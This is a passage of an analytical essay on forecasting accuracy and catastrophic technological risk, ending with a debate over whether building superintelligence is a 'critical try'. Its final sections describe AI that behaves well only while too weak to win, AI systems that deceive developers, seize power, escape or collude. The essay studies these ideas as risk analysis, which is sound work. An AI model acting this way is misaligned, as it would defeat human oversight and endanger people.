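| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 | 5.9 |

The actual errors grew with the horizon and shrank with more data roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond explained this by assuming that good years and bad years each tend to come in runs. The model then fits well, but they chose the strength of this effect to match the errors. When they estimated the strength from the individual technologies instead, it was much weaker, and their tests rejected that value. They also found some evidence that progress was slower than forecast on horizons beyond about 11 years.

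The selection of the 53 technologies makes forecasting look easier than it is. It used each complete series to decide whether a technology was improving, but a forecaster at the time would not have known how the series ended. This excluded nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Experts also underestimated American nuclear costs by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

Faster-improving technologies also had larger shocks. Farmer and Lafond's fitted line gives a typical shock of about 10 per cent for a technology whose cost falls by about 10 per cent a year, and a factor of about 1.5 (0.40 on the logarithmic scale) for one whose cost falls by 39 per cent a year. With 16 past changes, the basic formula gives a typical ten-year error of a factor of 1.5 for the slow technology and 5.6 for the fast one. These errors equal about 4.2 and 3.5 years of progress, respectively. Fast progress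 therefore makes it harder to predict how good a technology will be on a given date, but not when it will reach a given level.

### Solar panels and structural breaks

Farmer and Lafond used their method to forecast the price of solar modules. A watt of capacity cost about 1,910 dollars in 1956 and 82 cents in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. The price had fallen by about 10 per cent a year since 1980, and if that continued, a watt would cost about 15 cents in 2030. The uncertainty was large because prices had strayed far from the trend in the early 2000s. The model's 95 per cent range for 2030 is from about 2 cents to a little over a dollar, and under the model there is a 5 per cent chance that modules will cost more than in 2013.

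The model has no separate term for structural breaks, which are lasting changes in the trend. Several technologies in the sample had one, so breaks contributed to the errors that Farmer and Lafond measured. Their error ranges therefore allow for breaks as frequent and as large as those in the sample. The ranges are unreliable for a kind of break not found in the sample, such as one caused by a machine taking over the research.

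### Why hyperbolic forecasts have fatter tails

A distribution has fat tails if extreme outcomes are more likely than under a bell curve. Farmer and Lafond found little sign of fat tails in their forecast errors. Hyperbolic growth produces them even from ordinary shocks, because a lucky invention raises both the level and the growth rate, and the faster growth then raises the level further. On an exponential curve, the same invention would raise only the level.

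The table shows how much a small error in the initial growth rate affects each curve. Both curves start at 1, and the hyperbolic curve's growth rate rises in proportion to its level.

| Initial growth rate | Exponential, year 15 | Hyperbolic, year 15 | Hyperbolic curve reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.8 | 2.5 | Year 25 |
| 5% | 2.1 | 4 | Year 20 |
| 6% | 2.5 | 10 | Year 16.7 |
| 7% | 2.9 | Infinite | Year 14.3 |

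If the forecaster assigns any probability to a rate of 7 per cent, the average forecast for year 15 is infinite. Roodman's simulated economies have the same problem. The dates in the last column vary much less than the levels. Someone who suspects hyperbolic growth can sensibly ask when a given level will be reached, but an average level for a given year is useless.

### Scoring Kurzweil

In his 1999 book, Kurzweil described life in 2009, 2019 and later years. He counted 108 predictions for 2009 and judged 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, meaning that they would come true within a few years. Together these gave him a success rate of 94 per cent. Volunteers who later assessed his 2009 predictions found about as many wrong as right.

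Part of the difference comes from how one reads the predictions. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), the science journalist John Rennie describes how Kurzweil defended his forecast of eyeglasses that project images into the eye. Kurzweil counted it as correct because some such devices existed, and noted that he had never said they would be common. Rennie also complains that some successes were hardly predictions. In 1990 Kurzweil foresaw people using networked computers for everyday tasks, but the French had been doing so for years on Minitel, a national online service.

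The score also depends on what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that people in 2009 would mainly use portable computers, and that these would commonly be embedded in rings and earrings. An assessor could count this as one false prediction or as one true and one false. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suspects that Kurzweil and his assessors divided the text differently and disagreed about whether "X is Y" means always, usually or at least once. Generous readings favour vague predictions, and a forecaster who adds detail does worse under strict readings.

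His predictions for 2019 did worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that the assessors called 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false. They could not decide on the rest. Many of the failed predictions concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that the other person would seem to be in the room.

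When predictions are graded true or false on a fixed date, one that comes true a year late scores the same as one that never does. This penalizes forecasters who get the direction right but the speed wrong. It also favors safe predictions, because correctly forecasting something obvious earns as much credit as correctly forecasting something surprising.

### Scoring AI 2027

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project instead graded its scenario AI 2027 by speed. A score of 1 means progress kept pace with the scenario, and 0.5 means it went half as fast. The quantitative predictions scored about 0.65 overall, and the group considered most of the qualitative ones on pace.

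This kind of score counts a forecast as partly right if the predicted progress arrives late, but it can make a large error in the predicted level look small. If the forecast is a 64-fold improvement in two years and progress runs at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the improvement after two years is only about 15-fold.

The result also depends on how one averages. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and most of those were on track. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. To keep computing power from dominating, the group preferred to average by category, which gave between 0.58 and 0.66. That seems reasonable, and the group deserves credit for choosing the less flattering method.

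Some scores depend even more on the starting point. METR's 80 per cent time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the AI Futures Project's original model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the project's published graph, which contained an error. The score for how much AI speeds up research was low mainly because the project had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025. The AI Futures Project (2026) told a reader that this arguably made the score too harsh.

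OpenAI's revenue was about 20 billion dollars a year, slightly ahead of the scenario's 18 billion. By the middle of 2025, the best model had solved 74.5 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, well behind the scenario's 85 per cent.

### Panels of forecasters

Other forecasters have erred in the opposite direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some experts in fields such as AI and others "superforecasters", who have an unusually good record of prediction. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores them on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Across all subjects, the two groups did about equally well.

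Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that language models scored much higher than the participants expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. General forecasting skill did not keep people from underestimating a fast trend. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that members of its more recent panel also raised their expectations of AI's effect on the United States over about nine months.

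Scores of this kind reward people for giving honest probabilities, which a count of true and false predictions does not. But the scores cover only questions that resolve within a few years, so they are weak evidence of anyone's ability to forecast 2050.

A survey of 421 people about 2025 had better results on benchmarks. The respondents came mostly through an AI newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table gives some of the results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

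| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

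These forecasters predicted only about a year ahead, which makes the comparison with the 2022 tournament uneven. Medians also hide individual errors, because guesses that are too high offset those that are too low. A test score can't exceed 100 per cent, which limits how far anyone can underestimate it.

Revenue has no such ceiling, and the median forecast for it was too low by almost half. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in the year, but it grew about 4.8-fold, from roughly $6.4 billion. At that pace revenue doubles about every five months, so the companies passed the median forecast only about five months early.

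## The argument that more powerful technology leaves less room for mistakes

A forecaster can be ten years wrong about when a technology will arrive without hurting anyone. Mistakes in building or using a powerful technology can do far more damage, and several writers argue that society can afford fewer and fewer of them. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Technology increases the greatest harm that a single act or accident can do.
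2. As costs fall, more people gain the power to do that harm.
3. Protection and good judgement improve more slowly than destructive power.
4. The probability of failure that society can accept therefore keeps falling.

The physicist Max Tegmark describes a race between the power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. People learned to handle fire by trial and error and invented the fire extinguisher after many fires. With nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and advanced AI, he wants people to get things right the first time, because they may not get a second chance.

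The astronomer Martin Rees stresses the second premise. In *Our Final Century* (2003), he gave civilization no better than even odds of surviving to 2100. He also bet that by 2020 "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event. Covid caused far more, so whether he won depends on whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, which investigators have not settled.

### Running out of room

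Von Neumann thought the industrial revolution had been safe as long as it had room to expand. Machines worked faster and faster, but human reaction times and habits still determined how long most processes took, so people used the extra speed to do the same things on a larger scale. By 1940, he wrote, even the larger countries of continental western Europe were too small to survive a major military defeat. Only Russia was big enough, and aircraft and nuclear weapons would soon make it too small as well, leaving the size of the earth as the only limit.

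Von Neumann did not believe that people could keep useful inventions and give up dangerous ones, because the two are too closely related. The only safeguard he could offer, in a passage reproduced in *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*, was a long series of "small, correct decisions".

That safeguard is demanding if every decision has to be correct. If each decision has a 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that 100 in a row are right is 37 per cent. But von Neumann also expected humanity to come through "after varying amounts of trouble", which assumes that humanity can survive some wrong decisions. In his closing paragraphs, reprinted as *Of Historical Note*, he added that most first guesses about the effects of new technology are wrong, so nobody should take present difficulties or proposed reforms too seriously.

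### How small the probability has to be

Suppose that a society wants to keep the total risk of a catastrophe over a century below 1 per cent. If it runs N dangerous trials in that time, and each fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The highest acceptable p is therefore

p = 1 − 0.99^(1/N) ≈ 0.01 / N

| Dangerous trials per year | Trials in a century | Acceptable failure probability per trial |
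|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 million | 100 million | 1 in 10 billion |

Such small probabilities are hard to demonstrate. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 10 million trials, engineers would need about 30 million trials without a failure. They usually have to rely on calculations, which can be wrong. If one safety calculation in a thousand has a serious flaw, and a flawed calculation means a 1 per cent risk of failure, the real risk is at least 1 in 100,000, however small the calculated figure.

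Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, shows how this can happen. Bostrom recounts in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that scientists expected a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The bomb yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of its two lithium isotopes would not contribute.

The table also assumes that the trials are independent. This is reasonable for human error or malice, but some dangers depend on a fact of nature that is the same in every trial. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed them. A thousand more similar tests would have added almost nothing to this risk.

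The more harm an accident could do, the less likely it must be for the risk to stay acceptable. If a society holds the expected loss (probability times harm) constant, doubling the harm halves the acceptable probability. A society that accepts an average of one death a year from a technology could accept an accident that kills 1,000 people every 1,000 years on average, or one that kills 2,000 people every 2,000 years. Some regulators are stricter. Dutch guidelines for hazardous plants reduce the acceptable frequency a hundredfold for every tenfold increase in deaths, so doubling the deaths cuts it to a quarter.

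This rule stops applying once an accident would kill everyone, because a more powerful technology cannot make that accident worse. Beyond that point, the acceptable probability of each accident falls further only if there are more trials. People who also count the loss of all future generations will set a much lower limit, but theirs stops falling at the same point.

The conclusion also assumes that the acceptable loss stays the same as technology improves, which often isn't true for ordinary accidents. People accept many deaths from cars because cars are so useful, and they might accept more from a technology that brought greater benefits. This reasoning is much less persuasive for an accident that would leave nobody to enjoy the benefits.

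### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. They have not drawn a black one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, and the world cannot reliably solve problems that require all countries to cooperate. People's motives also vary widely, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy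 civilization even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | A nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery |
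| 2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to use destructive technology | A nuclear first strike that the other side cannot answer |
| 2b | Many people profit from slightly harmful acts that add up to a disaster | Global warming of 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3 |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody would knowingly accept | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Type 1 combines the first two premises. The more harm a technology can do, the fewer people need to have it for civilization to end. Suppose five moderately skilled people need a year to build a small nuclear bomb. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive in that world. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that kills billions, he expects civilization would end within a few years.

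Bostrom estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who want to cause such harm, would cut Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. The effect is small because nobody knows how many such people a disaster would require. It might take one person or a million. If the number required is equally likely to fall within each power of ten in that range, halving the group shrinks it by only 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 10 per cent of a range of three powers of ten or 5 per cent of a range of six.

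Bostrom therefore looks to much stronger policing and global governance. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a device that continuously records sound and video, which computers check. This would cost 140 dollars per person each year, or roughly 1 per cent of world output. He acknowledges that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and he does not say whether the benefits would outweigh the dangers.

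He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. His thought experiments support this modest claim, but they don't show how probable a black ball is or whether the danger is growing.

### The "dangerous decade"

Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, tried to calculate how fast the danger grows as more people gain access to a technology. If each of n groups has the same yearly probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe within T years is

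P = 1 − (1 − p)^(nT)

If 100 groups each have a 0.00001 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance that one occurs takes about 3,000 years to reach 95 per cent. When Shovelain and Turchin let the number of groups grow exponentially, that chance rises from negligible to almost certain in about ten years. They thought this "dangerous decade" could begin as early as the 2020s.

Their paper is an unfinished draft with several mistakes. To allow for growth, they put the current number of groups into the formula and multiply it by all the years that have passed, as if every group had existed from the start. In a note in the draft, someone asks why this isn't allowed. The correct method is to add up the number of groups in each year. They also say the number of groups doubles every two years, but their exponent of 0.5 a year gives a doubling time of ln 2 / 0.5, or 1.4 years.

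These mistakes make the predicted catastrophe come much sooner. Starting from one group and a p of 0.00001, the draft's formula reaches even odds of catastrophe in about year 17. Adding up the groups correctly moves that date to year 21, and using the stated doubling time moves it to year 29. Another error, in the comparison with a world without growth, makes growth look less important than it is. The draft's table gives that world a 95 per cent chance of catastrophe within 200 years, but the draft's formula gives 18 per cent.

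The model is easier to check when rebuilt with a hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe per year if none has happened yet. If the rate starts at h₀ and grows exponentially at rate k, the chance of a catastrophe by year t is

P(t) = 1 − exp[−(h₀/k)(e^(kt) − 1)]

The next table compares this with slower kinds of growth. In every row, the hazard rate starts at 1 in 100,000 a year.

| Hazard rate | Year when total risk reaches 10% | 50% | 90% |
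|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10,536 | 69,315 | 230,259 |
| Rises by 1 in 100,000 every year | 144 | 371 | 678 |
| Doubles every 10 years | 95 | 122 | 140 |
| Doubles every 4 years | 43 | 54 | 61 |
| Doubles every 2 years | 24 | 29 | 33 |

The corrected calculation still gives a dangerous period of about a decade, but that length depends entirely on the assumed doubling time. If the hazard grows exponentially, total risk takes about 4.5 doublings to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. That is nine years if the hazard doubles every two years, and 45 years if it doubles every ten.

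Shovelain and Turchin are also right that the starting risk matters little. As in the forecasts of human-level AI, a tenfold error in the starting level moves the date by only a few years. Here the shift is just under seven years; they get five because their exponent is too high. But if the hazard doubles every four years instead of every two, even odds come 25 years later.

The two-year figure comes from Moore's law and similar trends. But most technologies improve much more slowly than chips, and the number of people able to cause a catastrophe need not grow as fast as chips improve. In a more pessimistic version of the model, the danger from each group also grows, and catastrophe becomes almost certain in less than three years. That result is unusable because the formula soon gives each group a probability above 1, a problem also mentioned in another note in the draft.

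The table also shows that the argument doesn't depend on exponential growth. Even a constant hazard makes catastrophe almost certain eventually, and linear growth brings it within centuries. Exponential growth matters because it can put most of the danger within one lifetime.

### Has the worst possible accident grown?

The first premise is clearly true over the long run. No medieval ruler could have destroyed a distant city in an hour. But destructive power has grown in jumps rather than steadily. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima was more than a thousand times as powerful as the largest conventional bombs of the war, and in 1961 the Soviet Union tested a bomb more than 3,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima one. Nobody has exploded a larger bomb since. The most powerful bomb in the current American arsenal has a yield of about 1.2 megatons, a fortieth of the Soviet bomb's. The number of warheads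 worldwide has also fallen far below its 1986 peak of about 70,000.

The severity of actual accidents has not kept pace with the harm that technology could cause. The deadliest dam failure (Banqiao, China, 1975) and the deadliest chemical accident (Bhopal, India, 1984) both happened more than forty years ago.

Commercial aviation has the best-known record of improvement. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, who study airline safety, calculated that a passenger boarding a flight between 1968 and 1977 had a 1 in 350,000 chance of being killed. Between 2018 and 2022 the chance was 1 in 13.7 million, about 39 times lower. Airlines now carry about ten times as many passengers in a normal year as they did in the early 1970s, but fewer of them die. However, the largest airliners can hold about three times as many people as those of the late 1960s, so the crash of a single aircraft can now kill more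 people.

Aviation therefore fits the argument's conclusion but not its pessimism, because more passengers and bigger aircraft required a lower probability of failure and engineers achieved it. Regulators now require that any type of failure likely to destroy an airliner occur no more than about once in a billion flying hours. But engineers had decades of flights and many crashes to learn from, and a crash kills hundreds of people rather than millions. Aviation's record shows that people can make a familiar technology extremely reliable, but it is weak evidence that they can do so with a new one.

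### Are more people able to do it?

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a response to Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson questions the second premise. He writes that he has yet to see a data series showing that guns, bombs, poisons, germs, aircraft or computer hacking are making it easier for small groups to do great damage, though many people say they are.

The record of terrorism supports his doubts. No attack since 11 September 2001 has killed as many people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money, and it sought weapons that could kill nearly everyone, but its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people.

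In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) thinks developing such weapons is probably far easier today. He worries that technology is gradually "democratizing Armageddon", and that advanced AI could speed this up. His central concept is the "recipe for ruin", a simple, cheap set of instructions that would let an ordinary person or small group do catastrophic damage. He believes people will probably discover one if research continues under present institutions, but says he will not argue for this in detail.

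Lower costs do not always put a weapon in more hands. Shovelain and Turchin calculate, based on the distribution of wealth in the United States, that halving a price triples the number of people who can afford something. For nuclear weapons, though, the price of the finished bomb is not the main obstacle. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) estimates that a modern American hydrogen bomb costs only about $8,000 per kiloton of explosive power. Yet only nine states have nuclear weapons, because plutonium and highly enriched uranium are hard to make and governments control them closely.

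Biology has fewer such obstacles, and prices have fallen fast. Sequencing a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and about $1,000 in 2018, a drop by a factor of 100,000. Shovelain and Turchin exaggerate when they write that genome sequencing became tens of millions of times cheaper in two decades. Reading a genome is also much easier than making a dangerous organism, so even the correct figure is weak evidence of how many people could cause a pandemic.

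Hanson reasonably asks for data, but a lack of past disasters would not settle the matter. In the fastest-growing case in the table, the total risk does not reach 1 per cent until year 17, then reaches 50 per cent just 12 years later. A clean record is therefore likely until quite late, whether or not the danger is growing. Better evidence would come from things that change before a disaster, such as the number of laboratories able to do dangerous work, how much skill the work requires, and how often attempts nearly succeed.

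### Does protection keep up?

Defenders benefit from technological progress too. Genetics helps people develop vaccines as well as pathogens, and programmers can use the same tools to find flaws in software and to fix them. In the hazard model, if the number of dangerous groups doubles every two years while better protection halves the danger from each group every four years, the total hazard doubles every four years. Even odds then come in year 54 instead of year 29. If protection halves the danger from each group every two years, the total hazard stops growing.

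How much the other two premises matter therefore depends on the third, which is the hardest to test because the balance differs between technologies. An attacker might need to release a pathogen only once, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people. Bostrom thinks adequate protection against nuclear explosions may be impossible. But new technology can also make people less likely to use a weapon. By the mid-1960s, missile submarines had made it almost impossible for either superpower to destroy the other's whole arsenal in a surprise attack, so both had less reason to strike first. This probably lowered the risk of war, even though the weapons were no less destructive.

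Nielsen points out that a recipe for ruin depends on circumstances as well as on the laws of nature. A pathogen that would devastate one population may hardly affect one that is already immune. The order of inventions matters too, since a missile shield is more useful if it exists before the missiles. He proposes a "Friendly World Hypothesis" as an alternative to Bostrom's view. It holds that it is extremely unlikely that any invention would make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even without stronger policing. He sees the two hypotheses as ends of a range.

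It is hard to know where in that range the real world lies. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and widespread magnesium sand. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire and would find the idea absurd until they learned enough chemistry. After that, a spark and a little oxygen could set the sand alight across the planet. The example shows that ignorance of a danger is poor evidence of safety, but it gives no reason to think Earth is like that planet.

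In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that the urn makes invention look random. He thinks that researchers could map possible technologies and locate the black balls before anyone draws them, much as a good mechanic can find the faulty part in a car because he knows how the parts fit together. The criticism is partly unfair, because Bostrom suggests that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour, and he wants people to develop protective technologies before the dangerous ones they protect against.

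A map would help most with dangers that experts already partly understand, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium. It would be less reliable for new discoveries. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine", so a map he drew then would have left out the atomic bomb. After reading about the speech in a newspaper, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which the bomb depends on.

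Ćirković also argues that totalitarian rule drives some people to want destruction, so mass surveillance could enlarge the apocalyptic residual, the group it is supposed to stop. His main example is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, which is weak evidence for a claim about real people. By Bostrom's arithmetic, even doubling the group would raise the risk only slightly. A surveillance system would do much more harm if a despot gained control of it.

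## Whether society can still learn from failures

In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air within three months of each other, killing all 56 people on board. British investigators put another Comet in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin until the metal cracked. Manufacturers then built stronger fuselages. Most technologies became safe in much the same way, through failures that society survived and studied. But nobody could study an accident that killed everyone on Earth. If the worst possible accident grows with the power of technology, people may lose their main way of making technology safe.

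### The case for trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasts two ways of managing risk. Under trial and error, people try new things and correct the mistakes. Under "trial without error", nobody may try anything until they can show it will do no harm. Wildavsky thinks the second rule leaves existing dangers in place and forbids almost everything, because people often can't know what a new technology does until they use it.

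Suppose an old technology kills 100 people a year. A replacement would kill 20 in its first year, while engineers correct its faults, and 10 a year after that. Over ten years the old technology would kill 1,000 people and the new one 110. A regulator who forbids the replacement because of the first 20 deaths would avoid a new harm by letting a much larger, familiar one continue.

Bans can also shift risk elsewhere. Contemporary Thinkers, a website about political writers, summarizes Wildavsky's example of a mildly toxic chemical with a long record of use. If a government bans it, companies may switch to a substitute they know much less about. Wildavsky therefore usually prefers resilience, the ability to recover and learn from errors, to predicting and preventing dangers.

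Wildavsky (1979) defended this view days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, he wrote that such accidents show that risk is part of life. The accident turned out to support his view fairly well. Part of the reactor's core melted but little radiation escaped, and American plant operators founded an institute that same year to share lessons from mistakes.

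Wildavsky accepted some exceptions. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe, people would have to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. In the example of the two technologies, if the replacement also has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, its expected death toll rises by 8,000, and the old technology becomes the safer choice.

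### What makes a try critical

An attempt is a critical try if its failure would prevent any further attempt. Whether it is one depends on who is trying and what they are trying to do, not on how likely failure is. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) points out that a sip from a bottle of water is a critical try for the drinker, because the water might contain a deadly poison, but people drink it anyway because it almost certainly doesn't.

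*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, discusses harder cases from space travel and war. Commenters added asteroids and climate change.

Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth, and engineers have time for two missions to deflect it, launching the second after they see the result of the first. The first mission is critical only if its failure could make the asteroid harder to stop, for example by breaking it into many deadly pieces. The second is critical because if it fails, the asteroid hits. One commenter prefers to call this a time limit, since the asteroid, not the mission, prevents further attempts. An earlier warning would leave time for a third mission, but extra time doesn't provide a second try when the attempt itself could kill everyone.

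The value of a second mission depends on what engineers learn from the first. Suppose each mission has a 20 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 4 per cent. If the whole risk comes from a possible flaw common to both missions, and nobody corrects it after the first failure, the chance that both fail is 20 per cent.

Yudkowsky uses Viking 1, a NASA lander on Mars, to argue that the ability to send software updates helps only with mistakes that leave that ability intact. In November 1982 engineers sent the lander an update to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. The mistake ended the lander's mission, but NASA was able to try again and later landed other spacecraft on Mars.

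France began building the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts, in 1929. In May 1940 the German army avoided its strongest part by attacking through the Ardennes forest, and France fell within weeks. French generals could lose one battle and fight another, but they could not restart the war with better defences. A critical try can therefore consist of many smaller attempts that are not critical. The defeat was not critical for the Allies as a whole, who returned to France in 1944.

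The reactor explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 contaminated land for generations, but Soviet engineers modified the other reactors of the same type and kept running them. The nuclear industry had a chance to try again, though the workers who died did not. According to a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, at least two people had described in classified reports before the accident how such a reactor could explode, and the authorities had judged the remedy too expensive.

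Climate policies such as carbon taxes and subsidies are not critical tries, because if one fails, a government can try another. But the damage done in the meantime is largely irreversible, since much of the carbon dioxide emitted will stay in the air for centuries. A geoengineering project might be a critical try if it had large effects that nobody could reverse.

People who say that humanity gets "only one try" often treat three separate claims as one: that failure is irreversible, that the attempt is unlike earlier ones, and that no earlier evidence helps.

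| Attempt | Is failure irreversible? | Is it unlike earlier attempts? | Does earlier evidence help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second of two asteroid missions | Yes, for everyone | Not very | Yes, a lot |
| Viking 1 software update | Yes, for the lander | Somewhat | Yes, but not enough |
| French defence in 1940 | Yes, for the government of the day | Partly | Some did, and some misled |
| Running the Chernobyl reactor | Yes, for the reactor and the area | No | Yes, if people use it |
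| One climate policy | The emissions are, the policy isn't | Usually not | Yes |

Earlier evidence helps somewhat in every row. Cases where it doesn't help at all are possible but rare. One commenter notes that if people fear a large bomb might ignite the atmosphere, they learn little about that risk from a safe test of a bomb a tenth as powerful.

Another commenter objects that every extinction is irreversible, so calling AI a one-try problem adds nothing to calling it an extinction risk. This is right if "one try" means only that the outcome is irreversible. A stronger claim about AI has to depend on how much the dangerous attempt will differ from earlier ones and how much people can learn beforehand.

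### Yudkowsky's argument about AI

Yudkowsky thinks that building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, is a critical try for humanity. If it turned against people and won, nobody would be left to build a safer one. He doesn't claim that experiments on weaker systems are useless or that researchers must derive everything from theory, and he complains at length that opponents attribute these views to him. His claim is that the experiments won't be sufficient:

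1. Researchers can safely experiment only on AI systems that could not kill everyone if the experiment went wrong.
2. An AI that reasons correctly will recognize that it is too weak to win.
3. Its good behaviour in that position is therefore poor evidence of how a more powerful AI will behave.

He compares this to testing whether someone can be trusted with a billion dollars by lending them ten dollars, which a clever thief would repay.

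Even without a clever opponent, small differences between tests and real use can be fatal. Yudkowsky's example is Mars Observer, a $813 million NASA probe that went silent three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidizer had leaked through a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience with other probes and understood the physics, but its tests on Earth had not reproduced 11 months of weightlessness. Yudkowsky thinks AI researchers understand their systems much less well and face a much larger gap between tests and real use.

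The example shows that such gaps can be fatal, but not how often they are. Viking 1, the first craft NASA landed on Mars, touched down safely in 1976 and worked for six years. Carlsmith cites the Moon landing as another complex task that people got right the first time. A former aerospace engineer commenting on Yudkowsky's essay estimates that about half of the cubesats (small satellites) launched up to 2009 never made contact or failed within days. The failure rate later fell to about 20 per cent. He thinks this was mostly because companies launched many copies of the same design and universities could buy parts that had already flown.

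The record in space is therefore mixed, and it comes from a field with well-understood physics. It gives some reason to expect trouble on a first attempt, but nobody can use it to estimate how likely failure is with AI. In his earlier *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that he wasn't claiming any of the difficulties would be impossible to solve if people had a hundred years and "unlimited retries".

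### How much evidence carries over

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano accepts that developers have to get AI right on the first critical try, but he expects them to learn a lot beforehand. Researchers can create small-scale versions of the failures they fear, including AI systems that deceive their developers. He also expects companies to keep training AI as its abilities gradually increase, so no safety method has to keep working across one enormous jump from weak systems to strong ones.

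Christiano worries mainly about institutions, because companies can build profitable AI products without solving the underlying problem, and their failures may not force them to solve it in time. This concession matters because trial and error works best when failures hurt the people who can prevent the next one. Airlines lose customers when their planes crash, but an AI company might gain customers before its product's worst fault appears.

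Sam Marks, another AI safety researcher, complained in 2022 that Yudkowsky, by emphasizing the critical try, played down trial and error with less dangerous systems. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Marks wrote that there will be critical tries, because each new level of AI capability brings some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe. But he expects that work with weaker systems can lower that chance substantially, depending on how long people have, how well they use the time, and how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger ones. He thinks Yudkowsky often explains how such preparation could fail without engaging with the best reasons to expect it to work.

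Carlsmith also stresses that developers can learn from failures that don't end humanity, for instance by catching an AI that tries to seize power. He then asks whether there has to be a first critical try, which he defines as the first time AI systems could disempower humanity if they chose to. People might prevent any single AI from reaching that position by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. Stopping a group of AI systems would be harder, because people would probably need some AI systems to restrain others, and all of them might join forces.

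Timing matters even if the AI systems don't cooperate. If a second system escapes six months after the first, people may have dealt with the first by then, but they may not have if the gap is only a few days. Yudkowsky replies to proposals of this kind that everyone dies if the arrangement fails, so it is a critical try too. He is right by the definition of a critical try, but the arrangement could still make failure less likely.

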